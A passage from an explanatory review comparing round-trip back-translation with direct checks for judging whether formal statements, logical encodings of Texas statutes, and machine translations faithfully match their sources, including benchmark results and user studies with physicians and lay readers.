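The round trip saves a lot of work for someone who reviews every flagged statement, but the direct check is the better choice here for someone who must avoid wrong statements, although its macro recall is almost five points lower. On Dafny, the round trip was better for both purposes.

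The drop on Lean is most likely due to its subtler mismatches. On Isabelle and Rocq, 92% and 83% of the mismatched rows, respectively, state the opposite of the original, which Amster and colleagues call the easiest defect to catch. On Lean, about half have a changed number or inequality, and an English description can blur the difference between "less than" and "at most". Some of the missed rows may also be mislabelled, because nobody proved that each changed number or inequality altered the meaning. Amster and colleagues accept that a few may not have.

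### What each part of the round trip contributes

Amster and colleagues removed or changed one part of the method at a time. To test the reconstruction, they removed the English description from the version whose judge also sees the formal text. Macro recall fell by 2.8 to 6.0 points, which put it below the direct check with hints on every language. So the judge's instructions alone do not explain the gain.

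Showing the request to the reverse step lowered the score by 0.8 to 3.0 points. Detection fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, while the share of faithful rows that passed stayed the same or rose. This is good evidence for hiding the request from the reverse step.

Showing the judge the formal text as well as the description lowered performance by 1.4 to 4.5 points. It raised mismatch detection on Lean by roughly 4 to 6 points, but it also raised the share of faithful rows that the judge rejected on the three mathematical languages by about 10 to 12 points.

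This fits poorly with one argument for round trips, that a judge who knows the request will see it in the output and approve too readily. On Lean, the direct check with hints caught almost every mismatch but also rejected nearly three in ten faithful statements. The bias towards approval appeared instead when a model had to *describe* the formal text. Plain English seems to help the judge mainly because unfamiliar notation no longer looks like an error.

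The hints list some of the rewrites used in the controls, so they might have revealed the answers. When Amster and colleagues removed several of these rewrites from the prompts, macro recall changed by at most 0.8 points.

### Stronger judges gain less

The researchers also tried other models as the judge, keeping Haiku for the reverse step. For these tests they used the weaker version, in which the judge also sees the formal text. The table gives macro recall on Lean and Dafny.

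| Judge | Lean, direct with hints | Lean, round trip | Dafny, direct with hints | Dafny, round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2 | 82.2 | 80.3 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.8 | 82.0 | 84.0 | 87.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 88.9 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 95.6 | 95.2 | 95.6 | 95.3 |

DeepSeek, with its reasoning mode off, did little better than guessing when it judged Lean directly, and the round trip raised its score by 27 points. Gemini gained nothing on these two languages and less than a point on the others. Using Gemini for the reverse step as well made no real difference.

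A single direct call to Gemini with hints also beat the best round trip with Sonnet on all four languages. For someone who wants only a verdict, a better judge is therefore worth more than a second step. There is a gap in this evidence, since Amster and colleagues did not test Gemini with the stronger version of the round trip, where the judge sees only English. But with the direct check already above 92% everywhere, there was little left to gain. (A round trip also gives the user a description to read, which these scores do not measure.)

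A second experiment with strong models had similar results. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) planted 160 errors in Lean versions of equations from the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, the US standards institute NIST's reference work of formulas, which they are formalizing. With Gemini 3.1 Pro translating the Lean into English and GPT-5.5 comparing, the round trip flagged 152 of the errors. GPT-5.5 flagged 155 when it judged the Lean directly. On 80 statements without planted errors, nearly all of them correct, the round trip raised 21 flags and the direct check raised 15.

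The two methods differed most on statements that had lost part of the source's content. The direct check caught all 12, while the round trip caught only seven. The round trip also cost more, at 6.5 cents per statement compared with 3.6 for the direct check.

### Why Mathesis found the opposite

In 2025, Yu and colleagues compared the two methods on Lean statements, and the direct check performed clearly better. The problems came from China's college entrance examination. Models wrote the Lean statements, and people labelled them. DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the descriptions and made all the judgments.

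| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct check | 73% | 100% | 0.85 |
| Round trip | 93% | 50% | 0.65 |
| Direct check, one clause at a time | 94% | 89% | 0.92 |

Here *precision* is most likely the share of accepted statements that are faithful, and *recall* the share of faithful statements that the method accepts. *F1* combines the two as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The paper is inconsistent, since it once describes the round trip's low recall as missed errors, which would reverse the meaning. But it uses "false positives" for wrong statements that the method accepts, which fits only the first reading.

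On that reading, for every 100 faithful statements, the direct check accepted all 100, along with 37 wrong ones. The round trip accepted only 50 of the faithful statements and about four wrong ones. It was far stricter, and F1 puts strict checks at a disadvantage because it doesn't count wrong statements that are correctly rejected.

The disagreement with claimcheck therefore comes partly from the choice of score. The round trip would have had the higher macro recall on any sample with fewer than about 66 wrong statements per 100 faithful ones, but with more, the direct check would have scored higher on macro recall too.

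However, the score doesn't fully explain why the round trip raised fewer false alarms than the direct check in claimcheck but many more in Mathesis. The choice of model may explain part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because a newer DeepSeek model gained the most from the round trip in claimcheck.

The instructions for the comparison probably matter more. In claimcheck, the reverse step leaves out meaningless structure, and the judge gets a list of harmless differences and is asked only whether the two texts make the same guarantee. Without such help, a judge may reject a faithful description because it is wordier than the original. An earlier version told the judge to be strict and to prefer flagging a mismatch.

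The material differs too. Amster and colleagues used short statements written by experts, each changed in one place. The examination problems are often long, with several conditions and newly defined terms, so each description can depart from the original in more places.

Mistakes by models can also be harder to see in English. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the Lean code sums a sequence over `range n`, which covers positions 0 to *n* − 1, but the problem needs positions 1 to *n*. A back-translator could fairly describe either sum as "the first *n* terms". No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so we can only guess how much each contributes.

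Yu and colleagues tested a round trip modelled on the one behind Lean Workbook, a collection of Lean problems that used back-translation to filter training data. According to Huang and colleagues, its makers took problems from AoPS, an online forum for competition mathematics, formalized them with a model they had trained, and kept about 25,200 pairs after filtering.

For this purpose, a strict check with many false alarms can be the right choice, because discarding a good pair does little harm when there are plenty more, while keeping a wrong one trains a model on the wrong translation. If Yu and colleagues' figures carried over, about 7% of the pairs in the collection would be wrong after the round-trip check, compared with 27% after the direct check. However, the remaining errors would mostly be those that back-translation hides, and a model trained on the collection could learn to repeat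 them.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) also reports a narrow win for the direct check. On DriftBench, its set of Lean statements with planted errors, the direct check had an F1 of 0.71 and the round trip had 0.66. With both methods set to raise false alarms on 3% of faithful statements, the direct check caught 63% of the errors and the round trip 59%. This workshop paper deserves little weight. It gives the size of the benchmark as 2,183 pairs, but the categories in its table add up to 2,132.

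### Comparing clause by clause

Liu and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by changing the comparison. Their first version of Monty checked whether the back-translation and the original statement implied each other, but was too sensitive to phrasing. The final version scores the texts clause by clause, and its judge ignores differences in wording and allows reasonable additions, such as an explicit range for an index.

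They compared five ways of scoring candidate assertions, measuring each by the chance that it scores a correct candidate above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is random guessing. A plain round trip reached 0.610 and a direct check 0.622. The clause-by-clause round trip reached 0.618 on its own and 0.659 when the judge also saw the method's parameters and documentation.

None of these scores is impressive. The round trip beat the direct check only slightly, and only once its judge had the context that the direct check had from the start. Liu and colleagues did not try a clause-by-clause direct check. Yu and colleagues did, and it was the best of their three methods, so the benefit may come from splitting the text into clauses rather than from translating it back.

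The benefit of splitting isn't certain either. Mei and Douglas ran the clause-by-clause direct check with GPT-5.5 as the judge. On their own formulas, 10.8% of the statements the check accepted were wrong, compared with 15.7% when GPT-5.5 judged each statement as a whole. But the check also flagged 54% of the correct statements, compared with 18% when they were judged whole.

Monty as a whole looks more successful. On its main set of 416 statements about Java code, the first assertion from Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open model, was right 75.0% of the time, while the assertions Monty returned were right 91.6% of the time. Monty gained this precision mainly by withholding an answer on about 72 statements, and the number of correct answers rose only from 312 to 315. Monty also compiles and tests each assertion, so the gain can't all be attributed to the round trip.

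As with claimcheck, stronger models had less to gain. On a subset of 96 statements, Claude Opus 4.8 was right 90.6% of the time on its first attempt and 92.6% of the time when Monty returned an answer.

Some of the test statements were deliberately false descriptions of the code, like those a programmer might write when looking for a bug. The models were much worse at formalizing these. A larger open model, GPT-oss, formalized 85.3% of the ordinary statements correctly on the first attempt but only 54.5% of the false ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that models tend to write assertions that look valid. If so, a model can "correct" a request while formalizing it. A faithful back-translation would reveal the change, and on the false statements the clause-by-clause round trip scored 0.744, compared with 0.690 for the direct check.

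### A false statement, faithfully translated

Like a misstated request, a false theorem passes a round trip if every step preserves its meaning.

Mei and Douglas found a clear case in Beyond Compilation, a collection of graduate-level mathematics paired with Lean. The source considers a function *f* that is holomorphic (differentiable as a function of complex numbers) on and around the unit disk, with *f*(0) ≠ 0. It claims that a single constant *C* satisfies

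|1 − Σₖ₌₀ᵐ *f*⁽ᵏ⁾(0)*z*ᵏ / (*k*! *f*(0))| ≤ *C*|*z*|ᵐ⁺¹

for every *m* and every *z* in the disk. Take *f*(*z*) = *e*ᶻ and *m* = 1. The sum is then 1 + *z*, so the left side is |*z*| and the claim becomes |*z*| ≤ *C*|*z*|². That requires *C* to be at least 1/|*z*|, which grows without limit as *z* approaches 0, so no constant will do.

The Lean version is an exact translation. It passed the round trip, direct checks by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the clause-by-clause check, and a check by a model trained to score formalizations. These results were all correct as judgments about the translation. Only a numerical check flagged the statement.

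That check converts a Lean statement into ordinary calculations, picks points where the statement should hold, and compares the two sides there. In Beyond Compilation it flagged 76 statements, including 41 that the collection labels as correct. Expert review found defects in all 41. The source was wrong in 37 and the translation in eight, so a few had errors in both.

The round trip and the direct check together led reviewers to only 12 faulty sources in this collection. Adding the numerical check led them to 31 more, for a total of 43.

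A language model can sometimes flag a false source because it knows the correct formula, but this is unreliable. Mei and Douglas tested Lean versions of seven misprinted equations from the NIST library, along with the corrected versions. The round trip flagged six of the seven misprints but also all seven corrections, so its flags didn't indicate which version was right.

Calculation can show which version of an equation is correct. The library printed one equation with the function θ₄ where it needed θ₂. At one test point, the sum on the other side of the equation is 1.5982, which agrees with θ₂, while the printed version gives 0.3972. The library's committee confirmed and corrected this misprint and two others.

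In another of their cases, the semantic checks missed a real translation error. The original statement lists the zeros of the Fresnel integral function by increasing absolute value, but the Lean version listed them by increasing real part. The zeros cannot be listed in that order, so the assumptions contradicted each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The back-translation passed, and Lean accepted the proof. Mei and Douglas caught the error by replacing the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. The proof still worked, which showed that it did not depend on what the theorem claimed.

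These mechanical checks also have gaps. The numerical check can't handle definitions, limits or infinite sums, and it may miss a formula that fails only at isolated points. It also passes a statement that covers too few cases, since the formula still holds in the cases that remain. A back-translation can reveal this error, for example if it reads "for positive *x*" where the source has "for all *x*".

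Combining the checks let fewer errors through but raised more false alarms. On Mei and Douglas's formulas, 4.8% of the statements that passed every check were wrong, compared with 15.7% for GPT-5.5's direct check alone. The share of correct statements flagged rose from 17.6% to 45.1%.

A numerical check can expose a false theorem because whether a theorem is true doesn't depend on what its author meant. A request for a program can only be judged against what the user meant, so no calculation could show that the shop manager looking for lapsed customers had asked for the wrong list.

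## Statutes turned into logic: agreement measured without an answer key

Amster and colleagues could count their check's mistakes because every pair in their benchmark was labeled faithful or mismatched. Most laws, contracts and safety rules have no such labels. In April 2026, Amrollahi and colleagues published a study that doesn't use them. A model translates a rule into a logical formula, describes the formula in English, and translates that description into a second formula. A solver then checks whether the two formulas agree.

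*Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the real goal, that a text and a formula mean the same thing, from a test that a computer can run in its place. Agreement between two formulas is one such test.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver usually has two parts, according to *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026). One handles "and", "or" and "not", and the other handles a subject such as arithmetic. To compare `days < 30` with `days <= 30`, a researcher asks the solver for a value that satisfies one condition but not the other, and it returns 30.

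The solver can compare two formulas only if they share a vocabulary, so Amrollahi and colleagues prepared a fixed one for each legal code. The traffic vocabulary has 186 functions and predicates, such as `on_roadway` and `speed`. The solver cannot detect differences that the vocabulary cannot express. For example, the wildlife vocabulary replaces long lists of protected species with a single property, so the solver cannot detect a missing species.

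### How an exception can change its meaning

Section 545.053 of the Texas *Transportation Code* requires a driver who is being overtaken to keep right when the other driver signals, and not to accelerate until the other vehicle has passed. Subsection (c) lifts both requirements "when passing to the right is permitted".

Let *p* mean that passing to the right is permitted, and *d* that the driver observes both duties. The rule with its exception is then

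¬*p* → *d*

When *p* is true, the driver may keep right or not. But a model could treat "does not apply" as a command and write *p* → ¬*d*, which requires the driver to break the duties. If the first formula is ¬*p* → *d* and the second is *p* → ¬*d*, the solver finds that they disagree when passing to the right is permitted and the driver keeps right, so the check fails even though the first formula is correct.

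In one of the study's runs, the check passed even though the meaning had changed. The model received subsection (c) with a short summary of the two duties. Its back-translation imposed the duties whenever "the passing is not on the right side". This turns an exemption into a duty and makes the duties depend on which side the other driver actually uses instead of whether passing to the right is *permitted*.

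The difference affects a driver about to turn left on a wide one-way street, where Texas lets others pass on the right if it is safe. If someone overtakes that driver on the left instead, the statute imposes neither duty, but the back-translation imposes both. Because the second formula came from this back-translation and was equivalent to the first, the first formula probably had the same flaw.

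### How often the formulas agreed

The study used 150 rules from the Transportation Code and 77 from the Parks and Wildlife Code. Claude Opus 4.6 formalized all of them, and GPT-5.2 formalized all but one wildlife rule, for which it produced no formula. When the two formulas for a rule differed, the system tried up to three rounds of repair.

As a separate test of meaning, Amrollahi and colleagues used a small language-inference model to compare each original rule with its back-translation. They counted a rule as having drifted if the model classified the two texts as unrelated or contradictory.

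| Rules and model | Agreed before repair | Agreed after repair | Drift among agreeing rules, after repair | Drift among failing rules, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% | 9.4% | 13.6% |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 13.7% | 34.6% |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% | 24.2% | 45.5% |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% | 20.0% | 37.5% |

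After repair, drift was 1.4 to 2.5 times as common among failing rules as among agreeing ones. Some of these percentages are based on very few rules (the 13.6% is 3 out of 22), but drift was more common among failing rules in all four rows. The difference also existed before any repair, at 24.1% against 15.1% overall, so it didn't arise only because repair left the hardest rules unsolved.

However, about 16% of agreeing rules across all the repair methods in the study were still flagged as drifting in meaning. Some of these flags were errors by the language-inference model, which classified "shall yield the right-of-way" and "must not enter the intersection" as contradictory, although they require the same thing of a driver at a stop sign. But when the researchers read a handful of the flagged rules, most had changed in meaning, usually through an inverted negation or exception.

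Only one part of the study compared the first formula directly with the statute. An author with training in formal methods read 25 of Claude's formulas without seeing the solver's verdicts. One of the 14 that had passed was not fully faithful, compared with three of the 11 that had failed, so the other eight failures were false alarms.

That split favours the check, but with only four faulty formulas, a split at least that favourable would arise by chance about 21% of the time. All four faults were also minor, such as a wrong bound or qualifier, so the sample does not show how well the check catches a formula that badly misreads its rule.

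### Finding the step that went wrong

When the formulas differ, the mistake may be in the first formalization, the back-translation or the second formalization. In a *diagnosis* step, a model receives the original rule, both formulas and the back-translation, checks the three steps in order, and names the first one that appears wrong. The system then redoes that step, using the model's explanation as feedback.

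Claude most often named the second formalization, in 55% of its traffic diagnoses and 60% of its wildlife diagnoses. GPT-5.2 named the first in 83% and 97%, respectively. Its first formulas may have contained more errors, but Amrollahi and colleagues suspected the prompt, because a model told to check the steps in order may settle on the first one it inspects.

They tested this in two ways. When they removed the fixed order from the prompt, the share of diagnoses naming the first formalization fell to 9% for traffic and 16% for wildlife, and most of the rest named the second. When they instead had Claude diagnose GPT-5.2's failures, the share naming the first was 48% for traffic and 45% for wildlife.

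The prompt's wording clearly had a large effect. But three ways of diagnosing the same model's failures gave very different answers, and the experiment doesn't show which was most accurate. For Claude's own failures, the author who reviewed the formulas also marked where each of the 11 failing rules first lost its meaning, and agreed with the diagnosis for seven of them.

Targeted repair is pointless if the diagnosis is poor. Redoing the first formalization means redoing everything after it, which is almost the same as starting over. For GPT-5.2, regenerating the whole loop worked slightly better than targeted repair: 127 of 150 traffic rules agreed instead of 124, and 65 of 76 wildlife rules instead of 60. When Claude diagnosed GPT-5.2's failures, the totals rose to 136 traffic rules and 72 wildlife rules.

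Diagnosis helped much more with Claude's own traffic rules. Targeted repair got 128 of them to agree, compared with 100 when the system redid a random step and 97 when it regenerated everything. On the wildlife rules, targeted repair beat regenerating everything by only three rules, and that advantage disappeared when the researchers averaged two repeat runs.

### What repair does to the meaning of a pass

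A person who wants to use the formalized law needs the first formula to be right. Redoing the back-translation or the second formalization leaves that formula unchanged, and these two steps accounted for about three quarters of Claude's traffic diagnoses. Such a repair removes a false alarm if the first formula was right, but if it was wrong, the repair removes the disagreement that signaled the error.

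One of the study's examples shows how this can happen. Texas forbids driving over an unprotected fire hose on a street without the consent of the fire official in command. Claude's first formula banned vehicles from any roadway with a fire hose on it unless the driver had consent. The back-translation forbade driving over the hose without consent, and the second formula required the vehicle to be stopped. The solver reported that the formulas differed.

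The diagnosing model identified the second formalization as the one to change and said it should require that the vehicle not be on the roadway, a condition the model had seen in the first formula. Claude made the change and the check passed, but the agreement was no longer independent evidence because the feedback had supplied the expression needed to match the first formula.

The first formula was also too strict. A car parked at the far end of the street violates it without driving over the hose. The back-translation also dropped the word "unprotected" and accepted consent from the fire department in general. Anyone comparing the back-translation with the statute could have noticed both changes, but the solver compares only the formulas.

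The drift counts suggest that this is a wider problem. The table combines both models and both legal codes.

| Result | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Formalizations that passed | 258 of 453 (57%) | 378 of 453 (83%) |
| Formalizations that drifted | 86 (19%) | 80 (18%) |
| Drifting formalizations that failed the check | 47 of 86 (55%) | 23 of 80 (29%) |
| Other formalizations that failed the check | 148 of 367 (40%) | 52 of 373 (14%) |

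Repair turned 120 failures into passes, but the number of back-translations that drifted from the original rule fell by only six. Most of the new passes were probably false alarms that had been cleared, which saves reviewers a lot of work. But after repair, the check also flagged a much smaller share of the rules whose back-translations had drifted. A pass on the first attempt is a different kind of evidence from a pass after three rounds of repair, so a system that shows these results to users should report them separately.

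Claude still failed on 22 traffic rules after repair. About 14 of them needed a distinction that the vocabulary lacked, such as the difference between being near a safety zone and being near its ends. In about five others, fixing one step introduced or revealed an error in the next. More rounds of repair would not have helped much with either problem.

### Why one mistake is enough

A wrong first formula passes the check whenever the later steps reproduce it accurately. The loop has then reached a fixed point where the two formulas agree but are both wrong. Making the same misreading in both directions can also cause this, but a single mistake in the first formula is enough.

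Suppose each of the three steps is right 90% of the time, that mistakes are independent, and that any mistake in the last two steps makes the formulas differ. A correct first formula then passes the check 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, and so does a wrong one. A pass therefore leaves the chance that the first formula is wrong at 10%, the same as before the check.

A pass can still be informative if some rules are harder than others at every step. Suppose half the rules are easy, with each step right 98% of the time, and half are hard, with each step right 80% of the time. The first formula is then wrong for 11% of all rules, 9.2% of those that pass, and 18.2% of those that fail. In this example, a failure is mainly a sign that the rule is hard. That would also explain why so many of the failing formulas in the blind review were faithful.

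Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, applied the same loop to medical devices. All 64 requirements for a dialysis machine passed. For a pump that delivers pain medication, 135 of the 144 requirements passed at first, and the other nine passed after one round of repair. They state that a formalization can pass checks like this one and still miss part of the intended meaning.

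They also had a model formalize each dialysis requirement five times and used the solver to compare the results. The formulas differed in 12 of the 64 cases. One pair of requirements set thresholds for flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", so it was unclear which threshold applied at exactly 200. Repeating the first formalization exposed this ambiguity. A round trip might miss it, because it starts from a formula that already reflects one reading, and the model can then describe and rebuild that reading perfectly.

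The model rewrote the 12 requirements until all five formulas agreed. This made the wording clear but did not show that the model had chosen the reading the engineers wanted. That is a good reason to show the user the final wording, as Hall and Eiers' system does.

One mistake is not enough to cause a false pass if the loop starts from a formula that is correct by definition. Karia, Bramblett and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks*, generated random formulas from a grammar, had a model describe each one in English, and had the same model turn the description back into a formula without seeing the original. Software then checked whether the two were equivalent. The original formula serves as the answer key, so if the description is wrong, the model has to make a second mistake that happens to undo the first. Karia and colleagues give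 the probability of such a false pass as

(1 − *p*ᵢ)(1 − *p*ₐ)*p*ₕ

where *p*ᵢ is the chance that the description is right, *p*ₐ the chance that the model formalizes a description correctly, and *p*ₕ the chance that a mistaken formula happens to match the original. If the first two are 90% and the last is 10%, false passes make up 0.1% of all attempts. With the same 90% accuracy at each step, the statute loop passes a wrong formula in 0.1 × 0.81 = 8.1% of attempts.

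The 0.1% figure assumes the two mistakes are independent. Karia and colleagues found that models often misunderstood which logical operator applies first. A model that gets this wrong in the same way in both directions makes both mistakes together, so false passes could be much more common.

The results are now mainly of historical interest because the 17 models tested date from 2024 or earlier. On most kinds of logical formula with more than 20 operators, no model recovered the original even half the time. Models' scores had a correlation of at least 0.7 with their scores on several other tests of formal translation and reasoning, but that correlation is across models, not individual formulas.

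Like Allamanis and colleagues' round trips for code, this test measures how well a model translates, not how well it reads a text it is given. The model has to interpret only its own English, which it wrote under instructions to make the formula recoverable. It never has to interpret an exception like subsection (c), which legislators wrote for drivers and courts.

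## User studies of people who read back-translations

Someone who uses an ordinary translation app to turn a letter into Finnish and back has to compare the two English texts without a solver or judge model, then decide whether to send the letter. Three experiments since 2021 have tested whether seeing a back-translation helps people who can't read the translation.

### Writing a message in an unknown language

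Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, showed 52 English speakers screenshots of web forms already filled in with, for example, a special request to a hotel. Participants wrote each request in English in their own words, and a system translated it into Czech or Estonian. They could rewrite the English as often as they liked before submitting the message and rating their confidence in the translation from 1 to 5. The researchers collected 2,486 finished messages.

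For each form, the software showed a random combination of three aids, or none of them. The aids were a back-translation, red highlights on English words that a model predicted would be translated badly, and suggested paraphrases. Native speakers of Czech and Estonian later rated the translations from 1 to 5.

| Aid shown | Overall translation quality | Participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | 4.24 | 4.15 |
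| Paraphrases | 4.17 | 3.61 |
| Highlights | 4.13 | 2.84 |
| All three | 4.19 | 3.81 |

(The paper's figures for messages written with no aid match those for paraphrases in every column. That looks like a copying error, because the paper also reports that confidence differed significantly between the two.)

Across all combinations, participants were about 0.6 points more confident when they saw a back-translation. Quality was less than 0.1 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

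The drafts suggest why quality stayed flat. The researchers compared the earlier and final versions of the messages that had a complete earlier version, about 31% of the total. When participants had only a back-translation, the match between the translation and their own English improved by 0.33 points from the earlier version to the final one, but the match between their English and the request on the form fell by 0.24 points. The match between the translation and the request, which is what the recipient depends on, rose by only 0.10 points, which was not significant.

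Participants made their text easier to translate but moved away from what they were supposed to say. Zouhar and colleagues think the raters may have been too strict and treated harmless rewording as a change of meaning. Still, anyone who rewrites a request until the back-translation looks right risks changing its meaning, because the back-translation then matches the new wording, which may no longer express the original intention.

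Some rewrites helped. "I teach my son English" was translated into Czech as teaching a son who is an Englishman, and a participant fixed this by changing "English" to "English language". Another participant changed "has expired" to "is out of date" in a sentence about an ID, which made the Czech worse by introducing a grammatical error and a verb meaning "became obsolete".

It is harder to say whether the extra confidence was unjustified. Most of the translations were good, with an average quality of 4.19, while average confidence was only 3.59. So on average, back-translations may have corrected excessive distrust. But users also need to know which translations to trust, and participants were poor at that. The correlation between confidence and overall quality was 0.14 across all messages. The paper doesn't report this correlation separately for messages with a back-translation.

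Participants' confidence also depended on things that have little to do with accuracy. One of the Czech systems was a faster, slightly less accurate copy of another. Its translations scored 4.19 for quality, compared with 4.33 for the slower system, yet participants trusted the two about equally (3.73 and 3.70). They sent the fast system about twice as many drafts per message, and Zouhar and colleagues suggest that its speed made up for the loss in quality.

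### Physicians and discharge instructions

In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) used Google Translate to translate 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions into Chinese. They then asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese whether they would give each translation to a patient who reads only Chinese.

The physicians first judged every sentence with no help. They then judged the same sentences again, 35 of them with a back-translation by Google Translate and 30 with a quality label. The labels came from a *quality estimation* model, which scores a translation without comparing it to a human one. Each label marked the translation as keeping the meaning, keeping most of it, or missing significant parts.

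Three bilingual physicians had judged which translations were accurate and how much clinical risk each carried. The table shows how often participants made the right decision on some of the riskier sentences.

| Instruction | Clinical risk of the translation | Right decision, back-translation | Right decision, quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three drugs to take | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
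| Two antibiotics, with doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Fainting due to a vasovagal response | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| A painkiller, with a warning not to drink or drive | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

On the six sentences with at least a moderate risk, the average was 87% with a back-translation and 46% with a quality label. The labels explain much of this gap. Of the nine translations with at least a moderate risk, the model rated two as keeping the meaning and five as keeping most of it, so a physician who believed the labels would have handed over those seven.

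But the back-translation did not improve the physicians' decisions overall. Mehandru and colleagues measured this with *confidence-weighted accuracy*, which rewards people for being confident when they are right and penalises them for being confident when they are wrong. For *N* decisions, each with a confidence *c* from 1 to 5, it is

(1 / *N*) Σ ± *c* / 5

with a plus sign for a right decision and a minus sign for a wrong one. With quality labels, the score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 (apparently in percent). With back-translations, it went from 7.9 to 8.6, which is no real change.

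Physicians with back-translations did better on bad translations, while those with quality labels did better on good ones. A physician who became more suspicious of every translation would also do better on bad ones, since refusing every translation catches every error. Suspicion can't be the whole explanation, because the back-translation group's results on single sentences ranged from 31% to 97%, but it probably accounts for part of the result. If suspicion leads a physician to withhold a good translation, the patient may leave with no written instructions in Chinese.

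Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two aids but did not test this. When asked what they would prefer, the physicians mostly wanted a plain statement of whether the translation was correct, an explanation of where the errors were, and categories of medically relevant errors.

### Four kinds of help with the same decision

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) recruited 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish and analysed the answers of 72. Participants read 20 English sentences about COVID-19 with Spanish translations and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual reviewer first. Bilingual annotators judged ten of the translations safe and the other ten unsafe. Most of the unsafe ones contained a planted error that changed the meaning.

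Each participant decided once without help and again with one of four aids:

- highlights on the Spanish words that a quality estimation model considered wrong
- a short assessment of the translation by Llama 3 70B, a language model from 2024
- a back-translation by Google Translate
- the questions and paired answers from *AskQE*, set out in a table with matching and differing answers in different colours

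The assessment is a direct check, and the user receives the result. The question table uses a round trip, with software doing part of the comparison.

| Aid | Right decisions before | Right decisions after | Good translations approved, after | Bad translations held back, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75% | 55% |
| Model's assessment | 63.4% | 69.3% | 71% | 68% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 81% | 62% |
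| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 85% | 69% |

Back-translation improved accuracy the most, by 11.3 percentage points. Ki and colleagues report this as 18.7%, the increase relative to the starting accuracy. The question table improved accuracy by 10.6 points, and its group finished with the highest accuracy, though not significantly higher than the back-translation group's.

Part of each gain may come from looking at the sentence a second time, since no group took a second look without an aid. The results for highlights give a rough idea of how large this effect could be. Participants who couldn't read Spanish had little use for marks on Spanish words, and one called them "pointless", yet accuracy in that group still rose by 5.4 points, a change that was not statistically significant.

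Compared with the back-translation, the model's direct assessment led participants to hold back slightly more of the bad translations, but also to reject more of the good ones. Amster and colleagues found a similar trade-off when models judged Lean statements. The comparison is weak evidence about current direct checks, though, because much stronger models than Llama 3 70B can now write the assessment.

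### When a back-translation reassures people wrongly

Ki and colleagues also counted *over-reliance*, which they define as changing a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the aid. It was lowest with back-translations, at 7.2% of decisions, compared with 7.8% for the question table, 10.0% for highlights and 13.3% for the model's assessment.

That ranking offers limited reassurance because the definition covers two very different mistakes: rejecting a good translation, which wastes a reviewer's time, and releasing a bad one, which can mislead the neighbour. The table shows how often each mistake occurred out of 360 decisions per group.

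| Aid | Good translation, approval withdrawn | Bad translation, released after all |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 20 | 16 |
| Model's assessment | 31 | 17 |
| Back-translation | 10 | 16 |
| Question table | 16 | 12 |

Back-translations scored well because they rarely led people to reject a good translation. They led people to release a bad one about as often as the highlights and the model's assessment did.

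Before seeing a back-translation, participants had correctly held back 91 of the 180 bad translations shown to that group. Afterwards they released 16 of those 91, or roughly one in six, but reversed their decision on 37 of the 89 they had wrongly approved. Reading the back-translations therefore fixed more errors than it caused.

Errors lost in back-translation can explain only some of the 68 bad translations that participants finally approved. In *AskQE*, about 88% of serious planted errors remained identifiable after Google Translate translated the text back into English. If that share applied here, about 12% of the bad translations would have looked fine in English, but participants approved 38%. They would therefore have approved at least a quarter of the bad translations even though the English they read contained the error.

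Some of these errors are easy to miss. One participant who used the question table described a case where one text had "mild" and the other "severe", and another reported missing "small but seriously important words". The table highlights such differences in colour, so readers don't have to find them unaided by comparing two nearly identical sentences.

### Why the results differ

The task explains much of the difference between the three experiments. A physician who sees a strange back-translation only has to refuse the translation, whereas Zouhar and colleagues' participants had to rewrite the English in the hope of getting better Czech. They could notice a problem and still fail to fix it, so the unchanged translation quality does not show that back-translations failed to reveal errors.

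Translation errors are much rarer in practice than in these studies. Mehandru and colleagues chose sentences that are hard to translate, and 13 of the 28 translations were inadequate. Half of Ki and colleagues' translations were unsafe to share. By contrast, Mehandru and colleagues cite a 2019 study of discharge instructions in which 2% of Google Translate's Spanish sentences and 8% of its Chinese sentences could have caused significant harm.

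Suppose Ki and colleagues' participants checked 1,000 translations, 80 of them bad, with the same accuracy as in the experiment.

| Result for 1,000 translations, 80 bad | Before seeing a back-translation | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bad translations released | 40 | 30 |
| Good translations held back | 281 | 174 |
| Chance that a released translation is bad | 5.8% | 3.9% |

Here, the main benefit of a back-translation is that people hold back about 107 fewer good translations. They also send ten fewer bad ones, but they still send 30, each now with a reassuring English back-translation.

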